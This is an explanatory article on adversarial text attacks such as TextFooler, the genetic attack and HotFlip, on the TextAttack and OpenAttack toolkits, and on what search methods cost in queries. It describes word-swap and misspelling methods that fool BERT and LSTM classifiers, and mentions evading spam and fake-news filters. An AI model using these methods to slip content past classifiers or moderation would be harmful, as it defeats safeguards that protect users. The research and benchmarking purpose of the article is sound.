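# Modular frameworks for text attacks and the benchmarking of their search methods

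## What is a text attack, and why was a shared framework needed?

A text attack is a procedure for changing the wording of an input so that a language classifier gets it wrong while a person would still read it the same way. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is replaced with "Spotless", the phrase is still praise, but the classifier labels it negative with 100% confidence.

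The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and the altered phrase is called an adversarial example. Researchers look for these examples partly because some people want to get past spam filters and fake-news detectors, and partly because adding the failures to the training data sometimes makes a classifier harder to fool. The victim models in this literature are mostly text classifiers from 2018 to 2020. Some are versions of BERT trained further on one task, and others are LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time. All are far smaller than current language models.

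### What the attacker knows and what the papers measure

TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks, makes a convenient running example. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced it and put the definition of an adversarial example in one line:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Here F is the victim model, X the original text, X_adv the altered text, Sim a score for how similar the two texts are, and ε the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. It is easy to check whether the victim's label has changed. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from the second condition, that the two texts must be similar enough.

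An attacker with black-box access can send texts to the victim and see the predicted label and the confidence, but knows nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or training data. An attacker with white-box access also has the parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which estimate how each possible change to the input would affect the victim's error. Each request to the victim is called a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it makes per text. Against BERT, TextFooler needed 166 queries on average for a one-sentence movie review and 1,134 for a full-length one.

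Two numbers describe how well an attack did. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack success rate as the percentage of attempts in which the attack finds a successful adversarial example for a given input. Accuracy after attack is the victim model's accuracy once every successful alteration has replaced its original. You can calculate one from the other if you know the accuracy before the attack. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on one-sentence reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 points out of 86, so its success rate was about 87%. Without the starting accuracy, accuracy after attack can mislead, because a poor classifier scores low even before an attack. Some papers lead with the success rate and others with accuracy after attack.

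A third measure, the percentage of words changed, approximates how much the attack damaged the text. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in one-sentence reviews, or about one in six. In full-length reviews it changed a smaller share, 6.1%, but that was still about thirteen words per review.

### The attacks and the datasets

Eight attacks, published between December 2017 and April 2020, recur in the comparisons. The two earliest mainly change single characters. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a white-box attack that uses gradients to estimate which character change would most increase the victim's error, so it doesn't need a query for every possible change. DeepWordBug, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), needs only black-box access. It finds the words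 that matter most to the prediction and misspells them ("Team" becomes "Taem") so that the victim no longer recognises them. Gao and colleagues considered black-box access the more realistic assumption. Their example was Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity and which anyone can query, though nobody outside Google can inspect the model.

Four more attacks swap whole words for words of similar meaning, and all four are black-box.

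- The genetic attack of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, keeps a population of altered texts and breeds the better ones together, taking replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.
- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and replaces words in an order that combines how much the victim relies on each word with how far its best synonym moves the prediction.
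- TextFooler deletes each word in turn to rank the words by importance, then replaces them in that order with counter-fitted neighbours, subject to a part-of-speech check and a similarity check by the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a sentence into a vector.
- The particle swarm attack of Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, moves a group of altered texts toward the best ones found so far, with substitutes from HowNet, a database that labels words with their smallest units of meaning.

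The last two attacks use BERT to generate the new words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) replaces a word with a blank, or inserts a blank next to it, and uses BERT to fill the blank. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) gives BERT the sentence without blanks and uses the words that BERT predicts are likely at each position.

The test texts are mostly reviews. MR contains single sentences from movie reviews, about 20 words long, labelled positive or negative. SST-2 is similar, with sentences of about 17 words. IMDB has complete movie reviews of a couple of hundred words or more, and Yelp has customer reviews of businesses, at around 150 words. SNLI has pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker usually rewrites only the second sentence, which averages eight or nine words.

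Short texts are much harder to attack than long ones. The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews but only 70% of SNLI pairs, and Alzantot and colleagues attributed the gap to SNLI's shorter sentences. With a cap of 25% on changed words, an attack can change only two words in a nine-word sentence.

### Why a valid change needs rules

Researchers took the idea of an adversarial example from image recognition, where it has a simple definition. The attacker adds a perturbation Δx to the image x and keeps its size, ‖Δx‖, below a small ε. The size can be the largest change to any one pixel, the Euclidean distance, or the number of pixels altered. If ε is small enough, a person can't see any difference, so the picture clearly still shows the same thing.

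A word like "good" can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a shade of grey can. Alzantot and colleagues write that in text "all changes are perceptible", and Zang and colleagues call a truly imperceptible change "almost impossible". Ren and colleagues still apply the image formula to text, where it requires subtracting one word from another, and it isn't clear what that would mean. They then add three requirements in plain English (no common misspellings, correct grammar, no significant shift in meaning), and these are what constrain their attack in practice.

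Some changes alter the correct answer, which is a worse problem than being visible. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if an attacker turns "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad movie", a sentiment classifier should change its label. Similarly, Zang and colleagues note that swapping "she" for "he" changes the output of a model that identifies gender, but proves nothing. Even a fluent substitution can change the correct answer. Given "the food was good" with the last word blanked out, BERT may well suggest "bad", which is grammatical. Garg and Ramakrishnan use that example to explain why BAE needs a separate similarity check.

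A text attack therefore needs explicit rules about which changes are allowed. In *Reevaluating*, Morris and colleagues sort these rules into four kinds and illustrate them with altered versions of a line of Shakespeare. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" breaks a rule about meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks one about grammar. A version full of stray digits and symbols breaks a limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but it might make a reader suspect tampering, which the fourth kind of rule forbids. Which rules apply depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, whereas someone distributing a pirated PDF doesn't need to hide the changes, because the people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind.

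A computer can apply such rules only if each has a numerical threshold, such as a minimum cosine similarity between two word vectors or a maximum share of words changed. These thresholds matter a great deal, and there is no obvious place to set them. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose strict rules for the word-swapping version of HotFlip: the new word had to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and common function words could not be replaced. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the SST test sentences that the victim had classified correctly. Four months later, the genetic attack reached its 97% success rate on IMDB. Those texts were longer, the victim was different and the attacker could change up to a fifth of the words, so comparing the two figures reveals very little about which algorithm searches better.

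### Every paper its own laboratory

This problem was harder to manage because hardly anyone between 2018 and 2020 used the same rules on the same texts. Most of these papers used IMDB, but with different models and limits. Alzantot and colleagues attacked their own LSTM on 1,000 correctly classified reviews, limiting the texts to 100 words and the changes to 20% of the words. Zang and colleagues used inputs of 10 to 100 words, allowed changes to 25% of the words, and attacked a different LSTM as well as BERT. Ren and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial examples against a third LSTM and a convolutional network. The reported average length of an IMDB review also varies, with these papers giving 229, 234 and 325.6 words, and Jin and colleagues giving 215.

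The code was also scattered, with each attack in its own repository. Morris and colleagues complain in *TextAttack* that researchers who wanted an older attack as a baseline often had to rebuild it without the source code and guess at details the publication left out. Rebuilding could change the results a lot. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler against their own BERT on MR, it left the victim model with 30.74% accuracy, while Jin and colleagues had reported 11.5%, even though the two models' accuracies before the attack were within a percentage point of each other. The difference could come from the victim model, the sample or the similarity threshold, and readers can't tell which from the two results tables alone.

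Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler's 99.7% success rate on IMDB with the 97.0% reported in the genetic attack's own paper. Morris and colleagues, in *Reevaluating*, objected that nobody could tell whether TextFooler's higher rate came from a better search method or from more lenient rules about what counts as valid. The same doubt applies to any claim of progress based on such a comparison. Loosening a threshold raises the success rate without any improvement in the method, and an author may do it without noticing.

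### Earlier libraries

Computer vision researchers had used CleverHans, a shared library for adversarial examples, for several years, and Morris and colleagues name it as an inspiration for TextAttack. But CleverHans covers images and keeps each attack in a separate module, so two attacks that use the same component do not share code for it.

Three libraries existed for text, but Morris and colleagues found each too narrow. They were presenting a competitor, so their descriptions emphasize the gaps. Trickster treats an attack as a search through a graph of possible texts, but it could not guarantee that the result satisfied a given constraint, which is a serious limitation in a field that depends on validity rules. TEAPOT evaluates altered texts after an attack has produced them, but it compared texts only by their overlapping runs of words, and only for attacks on machine translation. AllenNLP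 Interpret could run attacks, but it was built to help people interpret a model's predictions. It offered two attack methods, one that removes words from the input and one that swaps words greedily by gradient. None of the three would have let a researcher run TextFooler and the genetic attack under the same rules.

Although the attacks were released in separate repositories, many of them differ from one another in only one component, according to a 2021 survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. TextAttack and OpenAttack, both first released in 2020, therefore assemble attacks from interchangeable parts, so that a researcher can replace one part without changing the rest. In TextAttack, these parts are a test of success, a source of changes, a set of validity rules and a search procedure. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16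 published attacks this way, and each runs from a single command on whichever victim model and texts the user picks.

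## How do TextAttack and OpenAttack take an attack apart?

TextAttack treats every attack as a search for a text that fools the victim model and obeys a set of rules. In the descriptions of the four parts of an attack, F is again the victim model, x is the original text, y is its correct label and x′ is an altered version of x.

The transformation T takes a text and returns a set of altered texts, such as every version of a sentence with one word swapped for a synonym. Each constraint C_j(x, x′) returns true or false, and an attack can have any number of them, from C_1 to C_m. The search space S(x) contains the altered texts that satisfy them all. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define it essentially like this:

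S(x) = { x′ ∈ T(x) : C_j(x, x′) is true for every j from 1 to m }

The goal function G(F, x′) runs the victim on an altered text and returns two things: whether the attack has succeeded, and a score for how close it has come. Usually any wrong label will do. In that case x′ succeeds if the victim's top label is no longer y, and the score is

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

where F_y(x′) is the probability that the victim assigns to the correct label. The search method decides which members of S(x) to try, and in what order.

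One application of T typically changes one word, and most attacks need to change several, so the search applies T again to texts it has already altered. S(x) therefore includes every text that repeated changes can reach while the constraints still hold. Even for a one-sentence review, S(x) can contain far too many texts to try one by one.

In these terms, the complaint about TextFooler's comparison with the genetic attack is that the two attacks searched different spaces S(x). A higher success rate can be credited to the search method only if both attacks use the same S(x), victim model, texts, goal and query budget.

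### One word swap, step by step

The search method reaches the other parts through two functions, which TextAttack's documentation calls get_transformations and get_goal_results. The first takes a text and returns altered versions that have already passed the constraints. The second runs the victim on those versions and returns the results. Here is how the TextFooler recipe gets from "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor":

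1. The search method ranks the words. It deletes each one in turn and records how much the victim's confidence falls. Suppose "Perfect" comes first.
2. The recipe checks that it may change this word. It never touches "by" or "the", because they are stopwords (common function words), but "Perfect" is allowed.
3. The transformation looks up as many as 50 of the nearest neighbours of "perfect" among the counter-fitted embeddings and builds a complete text from each.
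4. The constraints discard some of these texts. "Perfectly", for example, would fail the part-of-speech test, because it is an adverb. "Spotless" passes.
5. The victim labels the surviving texts, at a cost of one query each.
6. The goal function scores them. The original text had a score of 0.01, since the victim was 99% sure of the correct label. With "Spotless" the victim is 100% sure of the wrong one, so the score is about 1 and the attack has succeeded.
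7. The search method stops. If no candidate had changed the label, it would have kept the highest-scoring one and gone on to the next word in the ranking.

The filter runs before the query, so a rejected candidate uses no queries, although running a sentence encoder on it still takes time. The deletions in the first step do use queries. They produce texts that need not satisfy any constraint, but these texts only guide the search and can never be its result.

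The search method doesn't depend on how the candidates were generated or why others were excluded, so a researcher can replace the genetic algorithm with beam search without changing anything else.

### Goals

Morris and colleagues built five goals into the first version of TextAttack, including untargeted and targeted classification. Untargeted classification accepts any wrong label, while targeted classification requires a particular one. Roth and colleagues point out that the two are the same on a task with two labels. They differ on SNLI, which has three labels, because an attacker might need "contradiction" rather than "neither".

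Unlike the usual attack, input reduction keeps the victim's label the same while deleting as many words as possible. It succeeds if the remaining fragment hardly supports that label. The attack's recipe has no constraint on meaning, because the purpose is to destroy the meaning.

The remaining two goals are for models that produce text, such as translation systems. One is to make the model produce an output that shares no words with the original output. The other is to get the lowest possible BLEU score, a measure from machine translation of how many words and short phrases two texts have in common. A goal function depends only on the form of the model's output, so the BLEU goal, which needs a string, works on any model that turns one text into another.

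The score matters as much as the test of success, since the search uses it to judge whether it is getting closer to a successful attack. A victim model that returns only a label, without a confidence, gives the search much less help because near misses can't be distinguished from hopeless attempts. TextAttack's *Releases*, the project's change log, lists a goal function added later for this "hard label" case.

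### Transformations

Most of the transformations swap words, and they differ in where the new words come from. Roth and colleagues compare these sources. Ordinary word embeddings put "east" near "west" because the two occur in similar contexts. Counter-fitting corrects this, but each word still has only one vector, however many meanings it has, so its neighbours may belong to the wrong sense.

WordNet and HowNet have a similar problem. They list a word's senses, but the attack often can't determine which sense applies in the sentence, so the result can read strangely. TextAttack's HowNet swap at least requires the new word to have the same part of speech and the same basic unit of meaning as the old one.

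A masked language model such as BERT, which predicts hidden words, takes the whole sentence into account when suggesting substitutes. Roth and colleagues judge its suggestions to be better, and it seldom proposes rare words that a reader would notice. But it is slow and uses a lot of memory, and the attack can't reuse substitutes from one text in another because they depend on the sentence.

Character transformations delete, insert or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters. The replacement can be a random letter, a letter from an adjacent key (to imitate a typing error), or a homoglyph, a different character that looks almost identical. TextAttack can also delete whole words, and a composite transformation pools the results of several others. For example, the recipe for TextBugger, a 2018 attack that mixes misspellings with word swaps, pools four character changes and an embedding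 swap.

These transformations return every candidate they can make, good or bad, without using the victim, the goal or the constraints. The exception is HotFlip's gradient-based swap, which uses the victim's gradients to choose words. That choice is arguably part of the search, so the division between transformation and search isn't completely clear.

### Constraints

TextAttack has four classes of constraint. One of them, pre-transformation constraints, limits where the transformation can make changes. These constraints can protect stopwords, very short words, words past a certain position, or words that the attack has already changed. If the input is a pair of sentences, they can protect one of the two.

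Overlap constraints compare the characters or words of the original and altered texts. They can cap the number of character edits (the Levenshtein distance), cap the share of words changed, or set limits on BLEU and two similar translation scores. Grammaticality constraints count new errors with the grammar checker LanguageTool, require the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one, or use a language model to reject words that don't fit their context. Semantic constraints measure the distance between the vectors of the old and new words, or of the two whole sentences. The sentence vectors can come from USE or several other encoders.

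Overlap, grammar and meaning appear both in TextAttack's original list of constraint classes and among the four kinds of rule in *Reevaluating*. The fourth kind in *Reevaluating*, that readers should not suspect tampering, has no class in TextAttack's original list. TextAttack's pre-transformation class groups constraints by when they run, whatever their purpose.

Recipes also differ in whether a constraint compares the new text with the original or with the text as it stood before the latest change. The choice makes no difference to a limit on how far one word vector may move, as long as the attack can change each word only once. It can matter a lot for sentence similarity. TextFooler's recipe compares each new text with the previous one, so a dozen small steps can each pass while the result drifts far from x. The same final text might then be valid when reached by one route and invalid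 when reached by another, which the definition of S(x) doesn't allow for.

The TextFooler recipe computes sentence similarity over a 15-word window and skips the test for shorter texts. "Perfect performance by the actor" has five words, so under these settings "Spotless" passes without being checked by the sentence encoder.

### Two recipes side by side

An attack recipe is a published attack written as a fixed choice of the four parts. Recipes overlap heavily. Half of the original 16 use greedy search with a word importance ranking, and six take all their new words from counter-fitted embeddings. Morris and colleagues list each recipe with its settings, so readers can compare TextFooler with the genetic attack line by line.

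| Part | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Untargeted classification | Untargeted classification |
| Transformation | Up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours per word | Up to 8 counter-fitted neighbours per word |
| Search method | Greedy, with words ranked by deletion | Genetic algorithm, 60 texts for up to 20 rounds |
| Words open to change | No stopwords, no repeats, second sentence only in pairs | No stopwords, no repeats, second sentence only in pairs |
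| Word meaning | Minimum similarity of word vectors | Maximum distance between word vectors |
| Grammar and fit | Same part of speech | A language model keeps the best 4 candidates at each position |
| Sentence meaning | Minimum USE similarity | No test |
| Amount of change | No limit | At most 20% of words |

The table shows that TextFooler differs from the genetic attack in more than its search method. It also uses a different number of candidates, tests grammar differently, adds a test of sentence meaning and doesn't cap the number of changed words. These last four differences all change S(x), some making it larger and others smaller, so TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing recipes "out of the box".

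The genetic attack raises a further difficulty because its search method creates new texts itself. It combines two altered texts, the parents, into a child by taking each word at random from one or the other. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a limit of two changed words. One parent has changed the first and second words, and the other has changed the third and fourth. Both parents meet the limit, but their child may inherit all four changes and break it. The original versions of the genetic and particle swarm attacks didn't check for this. Yoo and colleagues added the check to their own versions so that these two searches were held to the same limits as the others.

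Morris and colleagues ran five of the rebuilt attacks on TextAttack's own models and compared the success rates with the published ones. TextFooler reached 88.7% against BERT on one-sentence movie reviews, close to the 86.7% that Jin and colleagues had reported. The genetic attack reached only 73.0% on IMDB, compared with the published 97.0%. Morris and colleagues expected a lower rate because they had run a faster variant with a stricter language-model test. The particle swarm recipe merges three HowNet synonym lists that Zang and colleagues had kept separate, which gives it more candidate words. Morris and colleagues call it "slightly more successful" as a result. On SNLI the difference was 13 points, though the victim models also differed. Rebuilding an attack in a common framework therefore doesn't guarantee the published success rate, but researchers can look up what changed.

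### Making a new attack by replacing one part

Morris and colleagues give the example of adapting TextFooler, which was built to attack classifiers, to attack a translation model. The new attack keeps TextFooler's search method, transformation and constraints, and the only new code is a goal function that requires every word of the output to change.

Users can adapt an attack to another language by replacing its transformation. Morris and colleagues show this with PWWS, replacing the English WordNet with a French version to attack CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT. Users can also build a new attack by specifying all its parts in one command. An example in the documentation attacks a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews using WordNet synonyms, greedy search, and limits of 12 character edits and 75% of words changed.

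To compare search methods, one can keep TextFooler's goal, transformation and constraints but replace its greedy search with the genetic algorithm. This third replacement leaves S(x) unchanged, so a change in the success rate is evidence about the search. The French and translation examples are useful for other purposes, but they change what counts as an attack.

Some combinations don't work. A gradient-based swap needs access to the victim model's gradients, and a translation goal doesn't apply to a classifier. TextAttack's reference pages list validation functions for both cases.

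### The engineering underneath

Parts are interchangeable only if they represent text in the same way, which is surprisingly hard to get right. Older attack code often split a text into tokens, the words or word pieces that a model reads, and threw away the original. This caused errors in capitalization and word boundaries. Morris and colleagues mention attacks that replaced a piece of a word with a complete word, turning "aren't" into "aren'too".

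TextAttack stores each text in an object called AttackedText, which keeps the original string and its division into words. The object can replace, insert or delete a word while preserving punctuation and capitals, and it supplies part-of-speech tags to constraints that need them. All the transformations and constraints use it, so two attacks can't differ merely because their authors split words differently. For sentence pairs, the object joins the two sentences into one string for the transformation and separates them afterwards. It labels them so that a constraint can protect the first.

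Victim models caused a similar problem. Some took raw strings and others took a data table, so Morris and colleagues first wrote code that inspected each model to guess its input format. "It was ugly, but it worked", they write, until the special cases piled up. Now the user puts a small wrapper around the model, with a single function that accepts a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. In the notation, F can be anything with that function, however it splits up the text.

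TextAttack caches the victim's output for each text, and whether the text passed the constraints, because population-based searches repeatedly return to texts they have already tried. Morris and colleagues measured the effect on 100 samples from SST-2 with BERT as the victim. The genetic attack averaged 1,029 queries per text, of which 736 were cache hits, so BERT had to process only 293. The particle swarm attack averaged 3,745 queries, of which 3,080 were cache hits, leaving 665 for BERT.

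So a "query" in these figures is any request by the search method, even if the victim model doesn't have to run. An attacker who pays an outside service per call and saves the answers would pay for 293 calls, not 1,029. Anyone comparing query counts between papers needs to know whether the totals include repeats.

### OpenAttack's seven modules

OpenAttack came out of Tsinghua University a few months after TextAttack. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, present it as a complement to the earlier toolkit. Their design differs from TextAttack's in that it standardises the work around an attack and leaves the attack itself mostly unconstrained.

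OpenAttack has seven modules. TextProcessor prepares the input by splitting text into words, converting them to and from their dictionary forms, identifying word senses, finding names and parsing sentences. Victim wraps the model and can supply its gradients, its confidence scores or only its predicted class. AttackAssist holds methods for finding substitute words and characters, plus a paraphraser that translates a text into another language and back. Metric contains measures such as the share of words changed, USE similarity and the number of grammatical errors. AttackEval runs the attack and reports the success rate, the quality of the altered texts, the number of queries and the time taken in seconds. DataManager downloads and stores the word lists and models that the other modules need.

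The seventh module, Attacker, is the core, and each attack has its own Attacker. AttackAssist corresponds roughly to TextAttack's transformations, and Metric to its constraints. But OpenAttack has no separate search module. The greedy loop is inside the TextFooler attacker, and the genetic algorithm is inside the genetic attacker.

Most of the measures in OpenAttack's Metric module can serve either as a constraint during an attack or as a measurement afterwards, which is neater than anything in TextAttack's first version. For example, you can run an attack without limiting grammatical errors and still count how many it made. TextAttack later added its own metrics module.

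### Sorting attacks by access and by level

Zeng and colleagues sort their 15 attacks by what the attacker can get from the victim model and by what the attack changes. They divide black-box access into three types. A score-based attack uses the victim's confidence, a decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, and a blind attack uses no information from the victim.

| Access | Sentence | Word | Character |
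|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | | FD, HotFlip, UAT, TextBugger | HotFlip, UAT, TextBugger |
| Scores | | TextFooler, PWWS, genetic, particle swarm, BERT-ATTACK, BAE, TextBugger | DeepWordBug, TextBugger |
| Decision only | SEA, GAN | | |
| Blind | SCPN | | VIPER |

TextAttack did not include six of these at the time. SEA paraphrases using rules, SCPN uses a neural network to paraphrase a sentence into a chosen structure, and GAN generates a new sentence with an encoder and decoder. VIPER replaces characters with lookalikes, FD is an early attack that uses gradients to swap words, and UAT searches for a single trigger that works on many inputs.

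The table is useful because it shows which attacks a given attacker could use. But Roth and colleagues argue that this sort of classification exaggerates the differences between attacks, since a trivial change to one component can move an attack to another category. TextBugger already occupies four cells of the table. Roth and colleagues prefer to classify the components.

### Do sentence-level attacks fit the four parts?

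Zeng and colleagues argue that TextAttack's framework is "naturally not suitable" for attacks that rewrite whole sentences, and that this is why TextAttack had none. The table gives this some support, because all three sentence-level attacks work without the victim's confidence scores, while TextAttack's loop uses a score to guide its search. SCPN generates its paraphrases without querying the victim, so there is very little search to separate from the rest. Many of the constraints don't carry over either. A paraphrase may have no word that clearly replaces "perfect", in which case a rule that the replacement must have the same part of speech can't be applied.

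SEA and UAT are also awkward to express in terms of S(x), because both learn changes that apply across many texts, whereas S(x) describes the altered versions of a single text x.

Still, "not suitable" is too strong, because the definition of T does not require it to change one word at a time. A transformation can be a paraphraser that returns ten rewritten sentences. A USE threshold can then filter them, and a very simple search can try the remaining ones in turn. TextAttack's developers later added back-translation, and the current TextAttack reference has a package of sentence transformations. But the four parts lose most of their usefulness on whole sentences, because the ready-made constraints and search methods mainly deal with individual words. As of 2026, none of the 24 recipes in the documentation paraphrases a whole sentence.

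### What the freedom gains and what it costs

OpenAttack's looser design made it easier to cover a wide range of attacks. Users can add an attacker by writing a procedure that takes a text and returns another. The OpenAttack package page links to an example that only shuffles the words of a sentence.

Zeng and colleagues claim two further advantages for OpenAttack, but TextAttack now has both features. OpenAttack worked in English and Chinese from early on, because a new language needs only a new TextProcessor. TextAttack has since added Chinese. OpenAttack could also attack several texts in parallel. This helped with the particle swarm attack, which took about 100 seconds per text, as a second process nearly halved the time. But TextAttack had a parallel mode, with one worker for each graphics processor, by October 2020, well before Zeng and colleagues presented OpenAttack at a conference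 in August 2021.

OpenAttack gives researchers less control over the parts of an attack. To run the genetic algorithm under TextFooler's rules, a researcher would have to open up an attacker and rewrite it, much as people had to with the old separate repositories. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested all 15 attacks on one BERT model. The attacks were so diverse that they found it hard to impose many common constraints. They capped each attack at 500 queries and left the other settings at their original defaults. Such a test can show which packaged attack did the most damage, but not whether the search method was responsible.

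TextAttack is better than OpenAttack for studying where higher success rates come from, because its rigid structure lets a researcher keep the search space S(x) fixed.

### Extensions of the scheme

Roth and colleagues organized their survey of token-modification attacks, which change individual words or characters and leave the rough structure of the text intact, around TextAttack's four parts. They divided these parts more finely, for instance by adding targeted goals for models that produce text. In one example, an attacker changes "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence so that "22°C" appears in the German translation.

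Their most useful refinement to search is separating the scoring function, which estimates how much a change would hurt the victim, from the order in which the attack makes its changes. Running the victim on a change gives an exact score. Estimating the effect from a gradient takes less computation, only a single backward pass through the model, but requires white-box access. A hybrid uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist and then runs the victim only on the shortlist. Two attacks can go through the words in the same order but score them differently, and calling both "greedy search" would hide that difference.

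The survey also regroups constraints by purpose. TextAttack classifies a part-of-speech match as a grammar constraint, but Roth and colleagues put it under meaning because it helps to remove synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. They also add a class called "performance" for rules that make the attack more effective. One such rule reduces synonyms to their dictionary form and then inflects them again to create more candidates. "Constraint" is an odd name for a rule that enlarges the search space, but listing it is useful because it can raise the success rate unnoticed.

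Other researchers have applied the four parts to new tasks. Simoncini and Spanakis (2021) extended TextAttack to named entity recognition in *SeqAttack*. In this task, a model labels the words that belong to names, such as those of people, places or organisations. When they changed "standings" to "ranking" in a sports report, for example, BERT no longer recognised "Super G", a skiing event, as a name.

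A model that labels every word needs a different goal function. One such function gives each word in a name 1 point if the victim now labels it wrongly, and 1 − p if the label is still correct, where p is the victim's confidence in that label. Words outside names score 0. The function divides the total by the number of words in names. If a sentence has two words in names, and the victim gets one wrong and the other right with 80% confidence, the score is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6.

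Simoncini and Spanakis also added constraints, and one of their experiments shows the effect a constraint can have. With a limit of five character edits, DeepWordBug fooled BERT on 78% of the texts. When they barred it from altering the names, the rate fell to 27%. The model, search method and edit limit were the same in both runs. The rule is drastic for this task, since the names are the words BERT has to label. For a sentence-level attack, they borrowed SCPN from OpenAttack, so the two toolkits turned out to be complementary.

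RobustQA, a 2023 toolkit by Boreshban and colleagues, covers question answering. In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) mention it among the predecessors of their own system, HITL-GAT, which they tried out on Tibetan. HITL-GAT instead divides the work into four stages, which are training the victim models, attacking them, building a benchmark from the results and testing newer models on it. The attacks replace Tibetan syllables with others that have similar vectors, look similar or are suggested by a language model.

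Human annotators review the texts in the third stage. An automatic filter first removes any text in which the edits exceed a tenth of its length. Three annotators then rate each remaining text from 1 to 5 for how acceptable it is as a version of the original, and the text enters the benchmark only if all three rate it 4 or 5. Human judgement thus acts as a final constraint, which Cao and colleagues apply only once, at the end, because it is too slow to use inside a search that tries thousands of candidates.

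### What is still maintained in 2026

TextAttack is still under development. Morris and colleagues released version 0.3.11 in August 2026, more than six years after the first paper, though the project page still describes the toolkit as "alpha". It now has 24 recipes, up from 16, including French, Spanish and Chinese ones and an attack that inserts invisible characters into the text. A newer feature rewords prompts and collects a language model's replies.

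OpenAttack appears to be dormant. RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack*, a March 2025 snapshot of its activity, shows that the last release was in September 2021 and the last code change was about two years before the snapshot.

Active maintenance makes it harder to compare results across years. TextAttack's change log records new default settings for the TextBugger recipe, a revision of the faster genetic recipe to match its paper, and a correction to query counts that had been too low. A recipe's name therefore doesn't fully identify an attack, and a paper that reports a success rate for "TextBugger in TextAttack" also needs to give the version number.

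## How does each search method work, and how many queries does it cost?

Suppose a text has W changeable words, each with T possible substitutes. An attacker can leave each word alone or replace it in T ways, which gives (T+1)^W − 1 possible changed texts, excluding the original. A sentence with 20 changeable words and 50 substitutes for each has about 10^34 of them before the constraints remove any.

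There is probably no general shortcut for searching so many texts. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that finding the best set of at most m swaps is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. They turn each number into a word with that value, give every substitute the value zero, and imagine a classifier whose output depends on how close the sum is to the total. A method that always found the best altered text could then solve subset-sum.

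Practical search methods therefore test only a small part of the space. They choose which texts to test next using the score 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y(x′) is the victim model's probability for the correct label. On a task with two labels, the attack succeeds as soon as a text scores above 0.5.

### A sentence with 1,023 variants

For example, a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "The charming actors deliver lively dialogue" positive with 95% confidence, for a score of 0.05. "The" is a stopword, so five words can change. If each has three substitutes and every combination passes the constraints, there are 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 changed texts.

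The scores below are invented. For each word, they give the best result the attacker can get by swapping only that word, and the result of deleting it.

| Word | Best substitute | Score after the swap | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | delightful | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| lively | animated | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| dialogue | talk | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| actors | performers | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| deliver | provide | 0.07 | 0.06 |

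No single swap fools the victim, but swapping in both "animated" and "talk" does, with a score of 0.62. "Delightful" is the best single swap, but no text containing it scores above 0.45, so a search that keeps it will fail.

Yoo and colleagues let every search method change each word at most once, and the example follows that rule. The counts leave out the one query needed to score the original sentence.

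### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search tries every substitute for every unchanged word, keeps the best text, and repeats the process from there. In the example, the first round takes 5 × 3 = 15 queries. Four words remain for the second round, which takes 12, and the later rounds take 9, 6 and 3, for a maximum of 45. In general, the maximum is T × W(W+1)/2, so the number of queries grows in proportion to W²·T, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples it.

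Greedy search fails on this sentence. It picks "delightful" in the first round because 0.30 is the highest score. In the second round, its best option is to add "animated", which brings the score to 0.36. It can't undo its first choice, so it uses all 45 queries without exceeding 0.45.

Beam search keeps the best b texts after each round instead of just one, where b is the beam width. With a width of 2, the first round again takes 15 queries, but the search keeps both "delightful" (0.30) and "animated" (0.27). In the second round, it extends each in 12 ways. One extension adds "talk" to "animated", scores 0.62 and ends the attack after 15 + 24 = 39 queries.

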